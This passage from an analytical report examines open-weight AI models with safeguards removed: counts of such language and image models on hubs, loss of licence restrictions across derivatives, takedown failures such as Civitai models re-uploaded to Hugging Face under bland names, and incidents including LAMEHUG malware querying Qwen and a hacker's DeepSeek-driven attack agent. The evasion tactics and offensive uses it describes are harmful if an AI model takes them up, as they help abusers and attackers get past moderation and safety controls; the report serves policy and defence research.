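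Other counts vary widely. 10a Labs reports that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used machine learning to identify 11,000 safety-stripped models. According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WYSU, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models of one popular type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The 2026 figure is well above 10a Labs' count of original models of every type, probably because Hugging Face's listing includes repackaged copies.

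### Image models for prohibited purposes

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) counted 23,947 image models that uploaders had advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. They searched eight hubs for 99 terms. The models they found dated from October 2022 to May 2026, and about 95 percent were adapters.

GPT-5 also classified these models by reading their pages, but here two experts checked random samples of 500 models at each of two stages. At the final stage, about 88 percent of the harmful labels were correct, and GPT-5 had assigned about 94 percent of the labels it should have. Wang and colleagues still call their total a lower bound, because some uploaders hide what a model is for.

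Their definition of "harmful" is very broad. They combined the rules of seven hubs and included anything that at least one of them prohibits or restricts. One of the earliest models in the collection draws Pokémon characters, which counts as infringing intellectual property. A model can belong to several categories:

- About 76 percent of the models offered sexual or nude content, much of which would be legal in many countries.
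- About 38 percent infringed intellectual property.
- About 4 percent offered violence, gore or horror.
- GPT-5 labelled 1,105 models as placing minors in sexual contexts and 935 as imitating real people.

Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models with harmful prompts, and another AI model rated the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. For the models' advertised purposes, the average score was 3.42, compared with 3.07 for their base models. The difference is modest because the base models could already produce much of this material.

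The count for real people looks very low compared with other evidence. Mai and colleagues cite an Oxford study that identified 35,000 model variants on public hubs that can produce non-consensual images of individuals. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after it changed its policy. Wang and colleagues collected data until May 2026, so they probably counted the models that remained after the deletions. GPT-5 also missed some names that uploaders had disguised by replacing letters with digits.

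A keyword search can miss many prohibited models. The study's search found 621 prohibited image models on Hugging Face, but links on CivArchive, a site that catalogues models from other hubs, led to 3,820 model files in 942 Hugging Face repositories. About 80 percent of those repositories had a blank description or none at all, so a search for suspicious words would not have found them.

### Why the totals cannot be added

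The three main censuses add up to nearly 45,000 entries, but that sum isn't a meaningful total. 10a Labs and Sokhansanj searched the same site over much of the same period, so many models must appear in both censuses. They also used different search terms, and 10a Labs may have rejected role-play models that Sokhansanj kept.

The studies also count different units. If someone posts a language model with its safeguards removed and four other people each post a compressed copy, 10a Labs would count one original and four copies, while Sokhansanj would count five repositories. If someone publishes three versions of an image adapter and another hub copies all three, Wang and colleagues would count six models.

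| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Repository, with originals and copies separate | Repository | Model version on one hub |
| Type of model | Language | Language | Image |
| Sites | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Eight hubs |
| End of collection | Early March 2026 | 9 September 2025 | 31 May 2026 |
| Human check | None | Sample of test answers | Samples of the models |

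Hubs labelled 9,760 of the 23,947 models in the image total as copies from elsewhere. Subtracting these leaves 14,187, but that is not a reliable count of distinct models. Some of the 14,187 are versions of the same model, and some of the subtracted copies may be the only surviving entry for a model that its first hub has deleted.

### Availability, downloads, use and harm

These censuses mainly measure availability, meaning how many models someone could find and download. A scam-writing model on a hub is available whether or not anyone downloads it, runs it, or is deceived by its messages.

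Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the collection, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. A single mainstream model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The image models averaged about 8,800 downloads each, but a few popular ones raised the average. Twelve had more than a million, and the most popular had 19 million. These figures don't measure the number of users.

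Application code is closer to evidence of use, because someone has built a product around a model. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to a safety-stripped language model. GPT-5 labelled 411 of them (25 percent) explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It labelled the rest ambiguous.

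Wang and colleagues found a much lower rate among projects that used the image models in their study. Two experts read the documentation and code of 1,102 GitHub projects and judged that 15, or 1.4 percent, were designed for harmful services. Most of the rest were general software, such as tools for designing image workflows or training models, and 240 had too little documentation to classify.

Differences between the two searches explain much of the gap between 25 and 1.4 percent. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of specific model files, which appear in many kinds of general software. 10a Labs also searched for words describing applications, so it was more likely to find projects that advertised a purpose. Its malicious category was broad, and no human checked its results. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people misuse these models.

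GitHub projects may also have few users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. A star is a bookmark, so it shows interest but not use. About 30 percent of the applications ran on one family of safety-stripped models, mainly because it was easy to install, according to 10a Labs. A rise in uploads may therefore have little effect on what people run. New applications began to increase in mid-2025, months before the surge in newly stripped models.

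Counts from hosted services are another partial measure. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Image models are easier to find on these services. Two API companies offered 3,930 of the image models that Wang and colleagues had identified, which customers could use without downloading anything. The companies did not disclose how often customers used them.

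AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examines how people used image applications that run on Hugging Face's site and reports an "apparent high prevalence" of non-consensual intimate images. This is stronger evidence of misuse than a count of files, but it covers only use on that site.

Evidence about private use is mostly anecdotal. WYSU describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. If the claim is true, it shows that someone tried to misuse a model, but not that the answers were accurate or that the person acted on them. None of the three censuses counts victims, financial losses or crimes.

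### The case for unrestricted models

People have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse. WYSU reports that security researchers use such models in defensive work and that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Some users complain that ordinary chatbots refuse harmless requests. A novelist writing a murder scene or a moderator classifying threats could easily have this problem.

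In an interview for the same story, the developer of one program for removing safeguards compared AI models to search engines and argued that a few large companies should not decide what information is acceptable. He also warned that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This is a reasonable objection to treating every model with its safeguards removed as abusive.

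The application counts partly support it. About 16 percent of the projects that 10a Labs found were tools for processing documents, and another 16 percent were for cybersecurity, where the same software can help an attacker or a defender. 10a Labs notes that the projects' developers deliberately chose a model without safeguards. That shows they wanted fewer refusals, but the reason could be fraud, fiction or impatience with a model that refuses too much.

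The argument is much weaker for an adapter advertised for making sexual images of children or of a named person who has not consented, because the advertisement makes its purpose clear. A useful census would count these models separately from general-purpose ones. Wang and colleagues come closest to this, although many of their categories overlap.

### Use restrictions that disappear

Some developers publish models under licences that forbid harmful uses and require anyone who makes a derivative to pass on the terms. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether those terms remain visible. They examined 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories and found 1,916 original models with use restrictions, which had 133,812 descendants within ten steps of derivation.

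The share of descendants that still displayed use restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

On this curve, about 59 percent of direct derivatives still show restrictions, compared with 35 percent after two steps and 20 percent after three. The restrictions disappear because someone has to copy them onto each adapted model's page, while the model keeps much of its parent's ability automatically.

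Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public pages which terms apply to a model. This was possible for 38 percent of direct derivatives and for more than half of models at some of the next three steps of derivation. By the seventh step, the share was 9 percent. The researchers call seven steps the "governance horizon", the point at which fewer than 20 percent of models have clear enough evidence of their terms. The threshold is their own choice, but raising it to 30 percent moves the horizon only to six steps.

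A missing notice does not cancel the original terms. Xu and colleagues measured what people could see on a model's page, not what a court would enforce. A hub may therefore still have grounds to act against a derivative with the wrong licence on its page, but it first has to discover the model's origin.

Other studies found similar losses with different measures. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that 119,898 of 908,449 connected models, or 13.2 percent, did not carry forward restrictive terms. These included Llama 3 derivatives that uploaders had relabelled as Apache 2.0. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when derivatives of Google's Gemma changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Neither licence contains Gemma's use restrictions, and Gemma's terms require people who distribute derivatives to give recipients a copy of those terms.

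More licence terms disappear when programmers put models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that restrictive clauses were removed in 35.5 percent of the links between models and applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 4.2 percent of AI-specific licences survived this step. The second result is more relevant to misuse because these licences often forbid particular uses, such as surveillance.

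Many popular models have no use restrictions that a derivative could drop. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading models. About 18 percent had a custom licence that included a use policy, and another 3 percent were Gemma models with a separate policy. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence is therefore closer to normal practice than Llama's.

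Xu and colleagues simulated ways for a hub to restore missing licence information. If derivatives inherited their ancestors' terms, the horizon would not move until the hub fixed at least half of the missing entries. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better, and moved the average horizon to about 20 steps when the hub fixed 75 percent of the missing entries. But the simulation treated models with no known terms as restricted by default, which would give them a clear status on paper but mislabel some of them.

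Better labels would mostly help people who intend to follow them, such as a company choosing a model for customer service. A licence notice on a model's page is unlikely to deter a fraudster who has removed the model's refusals.

### Counting a developer's own derivatives

None of these censuses is a developer's count of derivatives of its own models. The only earlier studies of safety-stripped models that 10a Labs mentions are academic. Pratt and Tanjaya found in 2024 that few developers shared information about applications built with their models, so a regular public count of harmful derivatives would go well beyond what was common practice at the time.

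Developers could count harmful derivatives of their models from public hub pages, as researchers have done, without seeing private use. Meta and Alibaba would have the most to count, since Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30 percent of the repositories in 10a Labs' data. Developers could also compare weights to find derivatives that don't declare their base model.

A raw total would unfairly penalise popular models. A family with 4,000 safety-stripped models among 200,000 derivatives has a rate of 2 percent, while one with 500 among 5,000 has a rate of 10 percent. The developer would need to publish both the total and the rate, along with its search terms, the date, separate figures for originals and copies, and the error rate in a manually checked sample.

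The first company to publish such a count might look worse than competitors that had not searched. A list of the models could also help people find them, but the company could avoid this by publishing only totals and sending the list privately to the hubs.

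## What happens when platforms take models down

Someone who asks a hub to take down a harmful derivative may want to erase it, make it harder to find, or keep new users from starting to use it. Hubs have little chance of erasing a model that many people have already downloaded. They probably do better at the other two goals, although nobody has measured the results well.

### From complaint to removal

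Suppose a woman finds an adapter on Hugging Face that makes sexual images of her. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, she can click "Report the repository" in a menu, choose a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working or other) and describe the problem. The site then opens a public discussion, which may draw more people to the adapter and to her. She can also email the company's safety team, as a spokeswoman recommended in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

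Hugging Face's staff can then ask the uploader to change the content, or they can lower its ranking, label it "Not for All Audiences", restrict interactions, disable or remove it, or suspend the account. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platform rules, quotes these options on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

Some of these measures are temporary. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of an application that the company had flagged the application's page after a private report about pictures in the gallery. The owner could still edit the page, and the employee offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the pictures or added safeguards.

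An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company's legal department. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders also have a right under the EU's Digital Services Act to take the dispute to a certified independent body.

The woman's chances depend partly on the ground for her complaint.

| Ground | Who can complain | What the complaint must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform rules | Anyone | The model or its page breaks the hub's policy | Anything from a warning label to a closed account |
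| Copyright | The copyright owner or its agent | Someone posted protected work without permission | The hub disables the file, and the uploader can contest this |
| Licence | Usually the developer that owns the rights | The derivative breaks the licence terms | Removal if the hub accepts the claim, otherwise a lawsuit |
| Criminal law | The victim, the police or a regulator | The files include illegal images or, in some places, an illegal generator | Removal and possibly prosecution |

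Copyright is a poor fit for her case because she may not own the photographs the uploader used, and the adapter may not contain copies of them. Only the base model's developer could make a licence complaint, and some licences, such as Muse Glimmer's, do not forbid harmful uses.

As Mai and colleagues explain, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US criminal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If the adapter's page displays sample images of the woman, the Act should cover those. It is much less clear that the adapter itself counts as an image, so Hugging Face might be able to meet the deadline by deleting the samples and leaving the adapter online.

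The hub also has to check her claim. Social media companies check a reported picture against known abuse images by comparing short codes that match when pictures are similar, but Mai and colleagues found no equivalent for models that target a particular person. The obvious test, running the adapter and comparing its output with her photograph, would create new intimate images of her. Other researchers have partly reconstructed training pictures from an adapter's weights, so a hub may eventually be able to compare her photograph with the weights directly. Mai and colleagues treat checking these claims as an unsolved problem, along with designing a complaint process that spares victims from reliving the abuse.

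### What the hubs prohibit

Wang and colleagues compared the published policies of seven image-model hubs. The table shows some of their results for the three best known.

| Subject that the policy prohibits or restricts | Civitai | Hugging Face | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in sexual contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likenesses of real people, including deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit sexual content | Yes | No | Yes |
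| Cruel violence and abuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illegal drugs and regulated goods | No | Yes | No |
| Self-harm and dangerous behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Infringement of intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These labels are approximate. In 2025, 404 Media found that Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not explicitly ban models that recreate a real person's likeness. The distinction matters because an uploader can publish a model of an actress without mentioning sex, and users can then make sexual content with it. The policy also banned phishing and scams, yet Wang and colleagues recorded no rule against spam and deception for Hugging Face.

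Takedowns on GitHub and Ollama have different effects because the two platforms distribute models differently. GitHub mainly stores application code. Of the 1,102 GitHub projects that used the image models Wang and colleagues studied, only six contained the model files. Deleting a scam application from GitHub would therefore usually leave its model untouched on another site. Ollama runs its own library, from which users can install a model with a single command, and does not have to follow Hugging Face's decisions.

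The catalogue site CivArchive publishes neither a content policy nor a takedown procedure. A victim who finds an adapter there may have more success complaining to the hub that stores the file.

### Gaps in enforcement and reporting

A strict rule has little effect if nobody looks for violations, and Wang and colleagues note that Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, tested enforcement on Spaces, the applications that people can run on Hugging Face's site. The researchers used an AI model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found checks on the output in 3 percent of them and checks on users' requests in none. They also asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so.

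Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings two days after AI Forensics published them. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked how many tools capable of making non-consensual intimate images the company had identified, how many it had removed, and how victims can notify it. She set a deadline of 20 August. She also cited Hugging Face's claim that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. A few creators already run such checks on their own Spaces, so the company could start by requiring them for popular image editors, even if it cannot cover every Space at once.

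The European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). The act also requires hosting services to publish moderation figures, which the Commission says include the number of notices they receive and the number of pieces of content they take down. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

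No hub appears to publish a regular count of the models it removes for misuse, broken down by reason and base model. Readers would learn little about models from a total for "pieces of content" that also included comments, datasets and pictures. The best-known figure, that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, comes from two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had collected data from the site.

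### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. It also reports that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI.

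Nvidia is best known for chips, but it also develops models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls it the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face (Lilly, *It's Official*, 2026). After the purchase, Nvidia would own the hub that handles complaints about its own models and those of its competitors. It would have a commercial reason to treat a dangerous derivative of its Nemotron model as an isolated case, and less reason to be patient with a derivative of a rival's model.

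Hugging Face already had ties to model developers before the deal, since its investors included Google, Amazon and Nvidia. But an owner can appoint managers and set budgets, which gives it far more influence over moderation than a minority investor normally has.

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will support open models "from every model builder" and will not require customers to use Nvidia's hardware, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). These promises mainly protect access to the hub and do not settle who would review a complaint about one of Nvidia's own models. Hugging Face could make bias easier to detect by publishing its removals and the number of complaints for each developer's models. The purchase might also improve moderation, because Nvidia can afford many more reviewers and Huang lists safety among the areas where it could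 help.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 mainly because of pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the first round of changes included bans on content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from content featuring real people and made that content harder to find.

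Civitai lost its card processor anyway. From 23 May, users could no longer buy its internal currency or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai also banned all models of real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hub, Tensor.Art, then announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment processors.

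Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, and other users had already begun saving them. 404 Media found a Discord channel where hundreds of members located deleted models and posted them on Hugging Face. Some shared a program that transferred the files in batches. The uploads had bland names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users could instead enter a model's old name or address on a separate archive site and follow a link to the new copy.

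404 Media used the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models to trace more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, to Hugging Face. The true share of survivors was probably higher, because people were still posting copies and may have used other sites. The ban still had some effect, because it removed the models' pages from the hub where most people had looked for them.

More than a week after 404 Media's report, Transformer found that the models were still on Hugging Face. One of them, which made sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been on the site for almost five months. After Transformer sent the company links to the models it had reviewed, Hugging Face removed some but left others up, and it did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

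Hugging Face could have searched for many of the copies without running them. Civitai identifies each file by a SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. Hugging Face could have compared its own files with the hashes of the deleted models, much as the archive site did to help users find them. The comparison would miss any altered file, but archivists were trying to preserve the originals, so it should have caught many of their copies. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes and notify one another when they remove a model.

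### Measuring where the models went

Wang and colleagues, who provide the main measurements of displacement, found 8,318 prohibited or restricted models on CivArchive. Civitai had already removed 997 of these (12 percent), but all 997 were still publicly accessible. Because the 12 percent is a share of the models found on CivArchive, it does not show how many of Civitai's deletions failed. Calculating that would require tracking every model Civitai deleted and checking for copies elsewhere.

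Wang and colleagues also found a sudden increase in April 2025. CivArchive held about 62 percent of the models in their data from that month, and 79 percent of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They call this a mass migration but say only that the policy "may have influenced" it.

This increase came before Civitai banned models of real people in May, so if it was a response to Civitai's rules, it was to the earlier ones. CivArchive also copies from other hubs, so a single large import could have produced the one-day jump without many uploaders deciding to move. On Civitai, new models of the kinds in the study fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. The evidence suggests that people copied a large collection to CivArchive while continuing to use Civitai.

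CivArchive depends on other companies to store its files and recommends Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's links to 424 Hugging Face accounts. About a third of those accounts' repositories contained more than 100 model files. Hugging Face could break thousands of links in the archive by closing a few hundred accounts, at least until someone posted the files again.

Closing those accounts would also remove models that may be harmless. Two repositories each held the same 9,982 files, just below Hugging Face's per-folder limit. Wang and colleagues identified only 365 as prohibited or restricted. The rest may include harmful models that the study missed, but Hugging Face would need to examine them before treating the whole collection as abusive.

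Some uploaders try to use moderation against people who copy their work. Four of them added 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases, unrelated to the images, to the pages of 12 image models. If someone copied one of these pages to a strictly moderated Chinese site, the phrases could trigger an automatic review or removal. The uploaders could also search for the phrases to find unauthorised copies.

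### Repackaged language models

Triangle104, a large repackaging account, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected data for its census. The account had posted 936 compressed copies of safety-stripped models, 11 percent of all such copies in the census. 10a Labs reports the removal but does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner was responsible.

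10a Labs says that copies of the removed models remain available. This is plausible because other people had repackaged many of the same models, but 10a Labs does not say how many of the 936 models still had a copy. Researchers could find out by searching for each one on Hugging Face and Ollama. They could also check whether other accounts began producing more copies after Triangle104 disappeared.

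Triangle104 was one of the three accounts behind 52 percent of the repackaged copies. From this concentration, 10a Labs infers that changes at a few repackaging accounts would affect availability more than similar action against the people who strip safeguards from the models. 10a Labs is right that repackagers make a model far easier to use, and few application developers will compress a model themselves if someone else has already done it.

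Removing the three accounts with 52 percent of the copies would not necessarily make 52 percent of the models unavailable, because other accounts may have copied the same models. If the largest repackager and two smaller ones had each compressed the same model, deleting the largest account's version would leave two others. The original would also remain available, and any of the at least 1,011 repackagers that 10a Labs counted could convert it. The largest repackager takes requests from the public and automates much of the work, so a replacement could copy its methods.

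Closing a large account may also harm a lot of legitimate work. RichardErkhov, the third of these accounts, had posted more than 26,000 models, including 364 copies of safety-stripped models. Removing the account would delete about 70 other models for every safety-stripped one. Hugging Face could avoid this by removing individual files.

Ollama may be a better place to intervene if the aim is to affect applications. Of the GitHub applications 10a Labs found, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Ollama's library also offers Dolphin, the safety-stripped model family those applications used most. Removing Dolphin from the library would inconvenience many developers, although those who had already installed it could keep using it.

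10a Labs has identified some good candidates for intervention, but it has not shown that acting against repackagers would reduce use. Showing that would require comparing downloads and new applications before and after a removal, and Triangle104 disappeared too late for the study to include such a comparison.

### The odds of removing every copy

Suppose hubs remove each public copy of a model with probability p, and success with one copy does not affect the others. If there are n copies, the probability that all of them disappear is:

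P(no public copies left) = pⁿ

If a model has three copies and hubs have an independent 90 percent chance (p = 0.9) of removing each one, they would remove all three 73 percent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). With ten copies, the figure falls to 35 percent, even though each takedown is just as likely to succeed.

Both numbers are realistic. Models in 10a Labs' census had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, or a little over three versions including the original. The 192 models from one producer, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 repackaged copies, or roughly ten versions of each model including the original. To have a 90 percent chance of removing all ten, hubs would need to succeed with each one about 99 percent of the time.

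In practice, attempts to remove copies are not independent. A shared list of hashes could let hubs find many identical copies at once, which would raise the odds of removing every copy. The list would not match compressed versions to the original, because compression changes the file, so hubs would need declared origins or a provenance test to find those. The odds can also be much lower than the formula suggests. If even one copy is on a site that ignores every complaint, the chance of removing every copy is zero.

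Private copies survive in every case, and anyone who has one can post it again years later. Files that spread through torrents are also hard to withdraw, as Hugging Face acknowledged in its 2024 comments to NTIA. Neither the Civitai ban nor the removal of Triangle104 is evidence that a hub can erase a popular model, and the 5,000 re-uploads are strong evidence that it cannot.

### Hiding models and discouraging new users

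In the same comments, Hugging Face argued that good platform governance could "drastically" reduce a model's availability. Besides removal, it mentioned warnings, gated downloads and steering people to safer models. The company gave no figures to support its claim, and it has an interest in persuading regulators that hubs can manage the problem themselves.

The Civitai case gives the claim some support. After the ban, someone looking for a model of a particular actress had to know that the archive existed, search it, and follow a link to a file with a meaningless name. This would probably stop some people who were merely curious. But it was a small obstacle for anyone who had joined the Discord channel or read about the archive, and Transformer's reporter said that finding the models "was not difficult". The meaningless names also made the files harder for moderators to find, so forcing models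 into hiding can make the next takedown harder.

Hugging Face has more control over models in Spaces, because visitors can use them on the site without downloading them. When the company disables a Space, visitors who never downloaded the model would have to find another service or learn to run it themselves.

AI Forensics showed that takedowns could affect a good deal of misuse. Its researchers set up image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week, recorded what visitors asked for and returned an error message every time. They logged 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83 percent sought to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample. Since every attempt failed, some visitors may have reworded a request and tried again, which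 would inflate the count. Even so, many people were clearly looking for a free tool that needed no technical skill, and takedowns are most likely to discourage such users.

Commercial hosts could still offer some of the removed models. The two API companies in the study by Wang and colleagues offered 1,517 models that matched entries on CivArchive. A hub that removes a model can warn such companies, but their customers keep access until the companies also take it down.

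## Incident reports that name an open-weight model

A complaint to a hub usually starts with a model found there, but investigators and journalists sometimes start with an attack or a suspicious project and find out which model the people behind it used. Between 2024 and 2026 they connected open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek to malware, military research, an influence operation and several hacking campaigns.

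### The LAMEHUG malware

In July 2025 Ukrainian officials received emails that appeared to come from a government ministry but had malware attached. According to The Hacker News (2025), CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency team, learned of the emails on 10 July, when people reported them as suspicious. The team named the malware LAMEHUG.

The LAMEHUG malware sent plain-language descriptions of each task to a language model over the internet and ran the commands that came back, whereas most malware carries its commands inside it. The tasks were to collect details of the victim's computer and copy documents.

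The LAMEHUG malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba trained for programming. Simonovich (2025), in *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, quotes CERT-UA's finding that the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service. There is little doubt about which model it used, because analysts had the program and could read its requests.

CERT-UA was less sure who sent the emails. It linked the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group that Russian intelligence controls, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement by SSSCIP, the agency that runs CERT-UA. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the malware to APT28 without qualification. MITRE may have had better grounds by then, because Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had also named APT28.

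Google says it discovered the malware in June 2025, before anyone reported the Ukrainian emails, but it did not publish the finding until November. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) credits Ukraine with finding the malware first. Neither account credits Alibaba or Hugging Face with the discovery, and it is unclear when either company learned of it. Simonovich and SSSCIP report no response from either company.

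Hugging Face had the better chance of noticing the attackers. Simonovich estimates that they used about 270 access tokens, the credentials that identify an account to the service. A filter looking for harmful requests would probably have missed theirs, because IT staff ask for similar commands every day. The same few requests repeated under hundreds of credentials would have been a better warning sign.

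Google found another piece of malware, PromptFlux, by searching a public collection of suspicious files for code that contacted Gemini, its closed model. Alibaba and Hugging Face could search the same collection for code that contacts Qwen or Hugging Face's service. They would not need access to anyone's machine, but they would miss malware that contacts a private copy of the model at an unfamiliar address.

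Qwen probably added little to the attack, because malware authors have long written such commands themselves. Simonovich judged LAMEHUG a proof of concept because its code was simple and the attackers made little effort to hide their use of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* similarly calls it a "primitive" testbed. The attackers also did not need a model stripped of its safeguards. One version of the malware had "uncensored" in its file name, but only because it posed as an image generator to tempt victims into opening it.

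### Llama in Chinese military research

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a tool they had built on Meta's Llama to gather and process military intelligence. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Reuters was the first to report on the paper, on 1 November, according to Nover, a journalist at GZERO Media.

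In the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) identify ChatBIT's base model as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July, so the exact version is slightly uncertain. It is clear who built ChatBIT, because the researchers put their names on the paper.

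The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as ChatGPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. The policy banned military uses and espionage, but Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta had few ways to enforce it on a public model. Meta had even less to enforce with Muse Glimmer two years later, because the Apache licence would allow the same project.

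Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, questioned how much the researchers had achieved with only 100,000 military dialogue records. She called that "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because a model keeps most of what it learned in its original training and so normally needs far less data for fine-tuning. But she was probably right that so few records would add little specialist military knowledge.

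Reuters found other examples in academic papers. Two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama to process police intelligence. Meta could have found such papers by searching academic databases for its model's name. Reuters asked Meta about ChatBIT almost five months after the ChatBIT paper appeared, and it is unclear whether Meta already knew about it. Regular searches would take little effort, though they would only catch people who publish what they are doing.

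### DeepSeek in reports from 2026

OpenAI learned of one operation involving private copies of open-weight models because a participant also used ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes the user as someone tied to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused this person's request to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad.

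According to OpenAI, the status reports suggested that the campaign against the prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own machines. CyberScoop names DeepSeek as one of these models but says only that the group "likely" used something other than ChatGPT to prepare the campaign against the prime minister.

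This is useful evidence about private use, which investigators rarely see, but it depends on the user's own account. An official writing to superiors may exaggerate an operation's scale or sophistication. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check the ChatGPT conversations.

A hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, left much more direct evidence. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the hacker's files after an AI agent accidentally exposed them to the internet. The team published its findings on 30 July 2026, according to IT Brew. The files included the agent's settings and session logs, which showed that it ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, though Unit 42 does not name the version.

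The hacker used DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek received the requests throughout. Unit 42 does not report whether the company noticed them or acted on them. The hacker had also tried American tools, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. OpenAI had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

This is nearly a direct comparison of two developers facing the same hacker, but only OpenAI has given its side. Nobody has published DeepSeek's logs or described its response, and DeepSeek could have restricted the hacker's account without telling anyone. Unit 42 also could not recover the hacker's conversations with OpenAI's coding tool, so it could not independently check how much the tool had refused.

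The AI agent did not break into any of its targets, because their security settings blocked its attempts. The hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but did so separately and largely by hand. Unit 42 still concludes that the agent showed a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". The logs support the narrower claim that the agent could find possible targets, test them and change its plan without further instructions.

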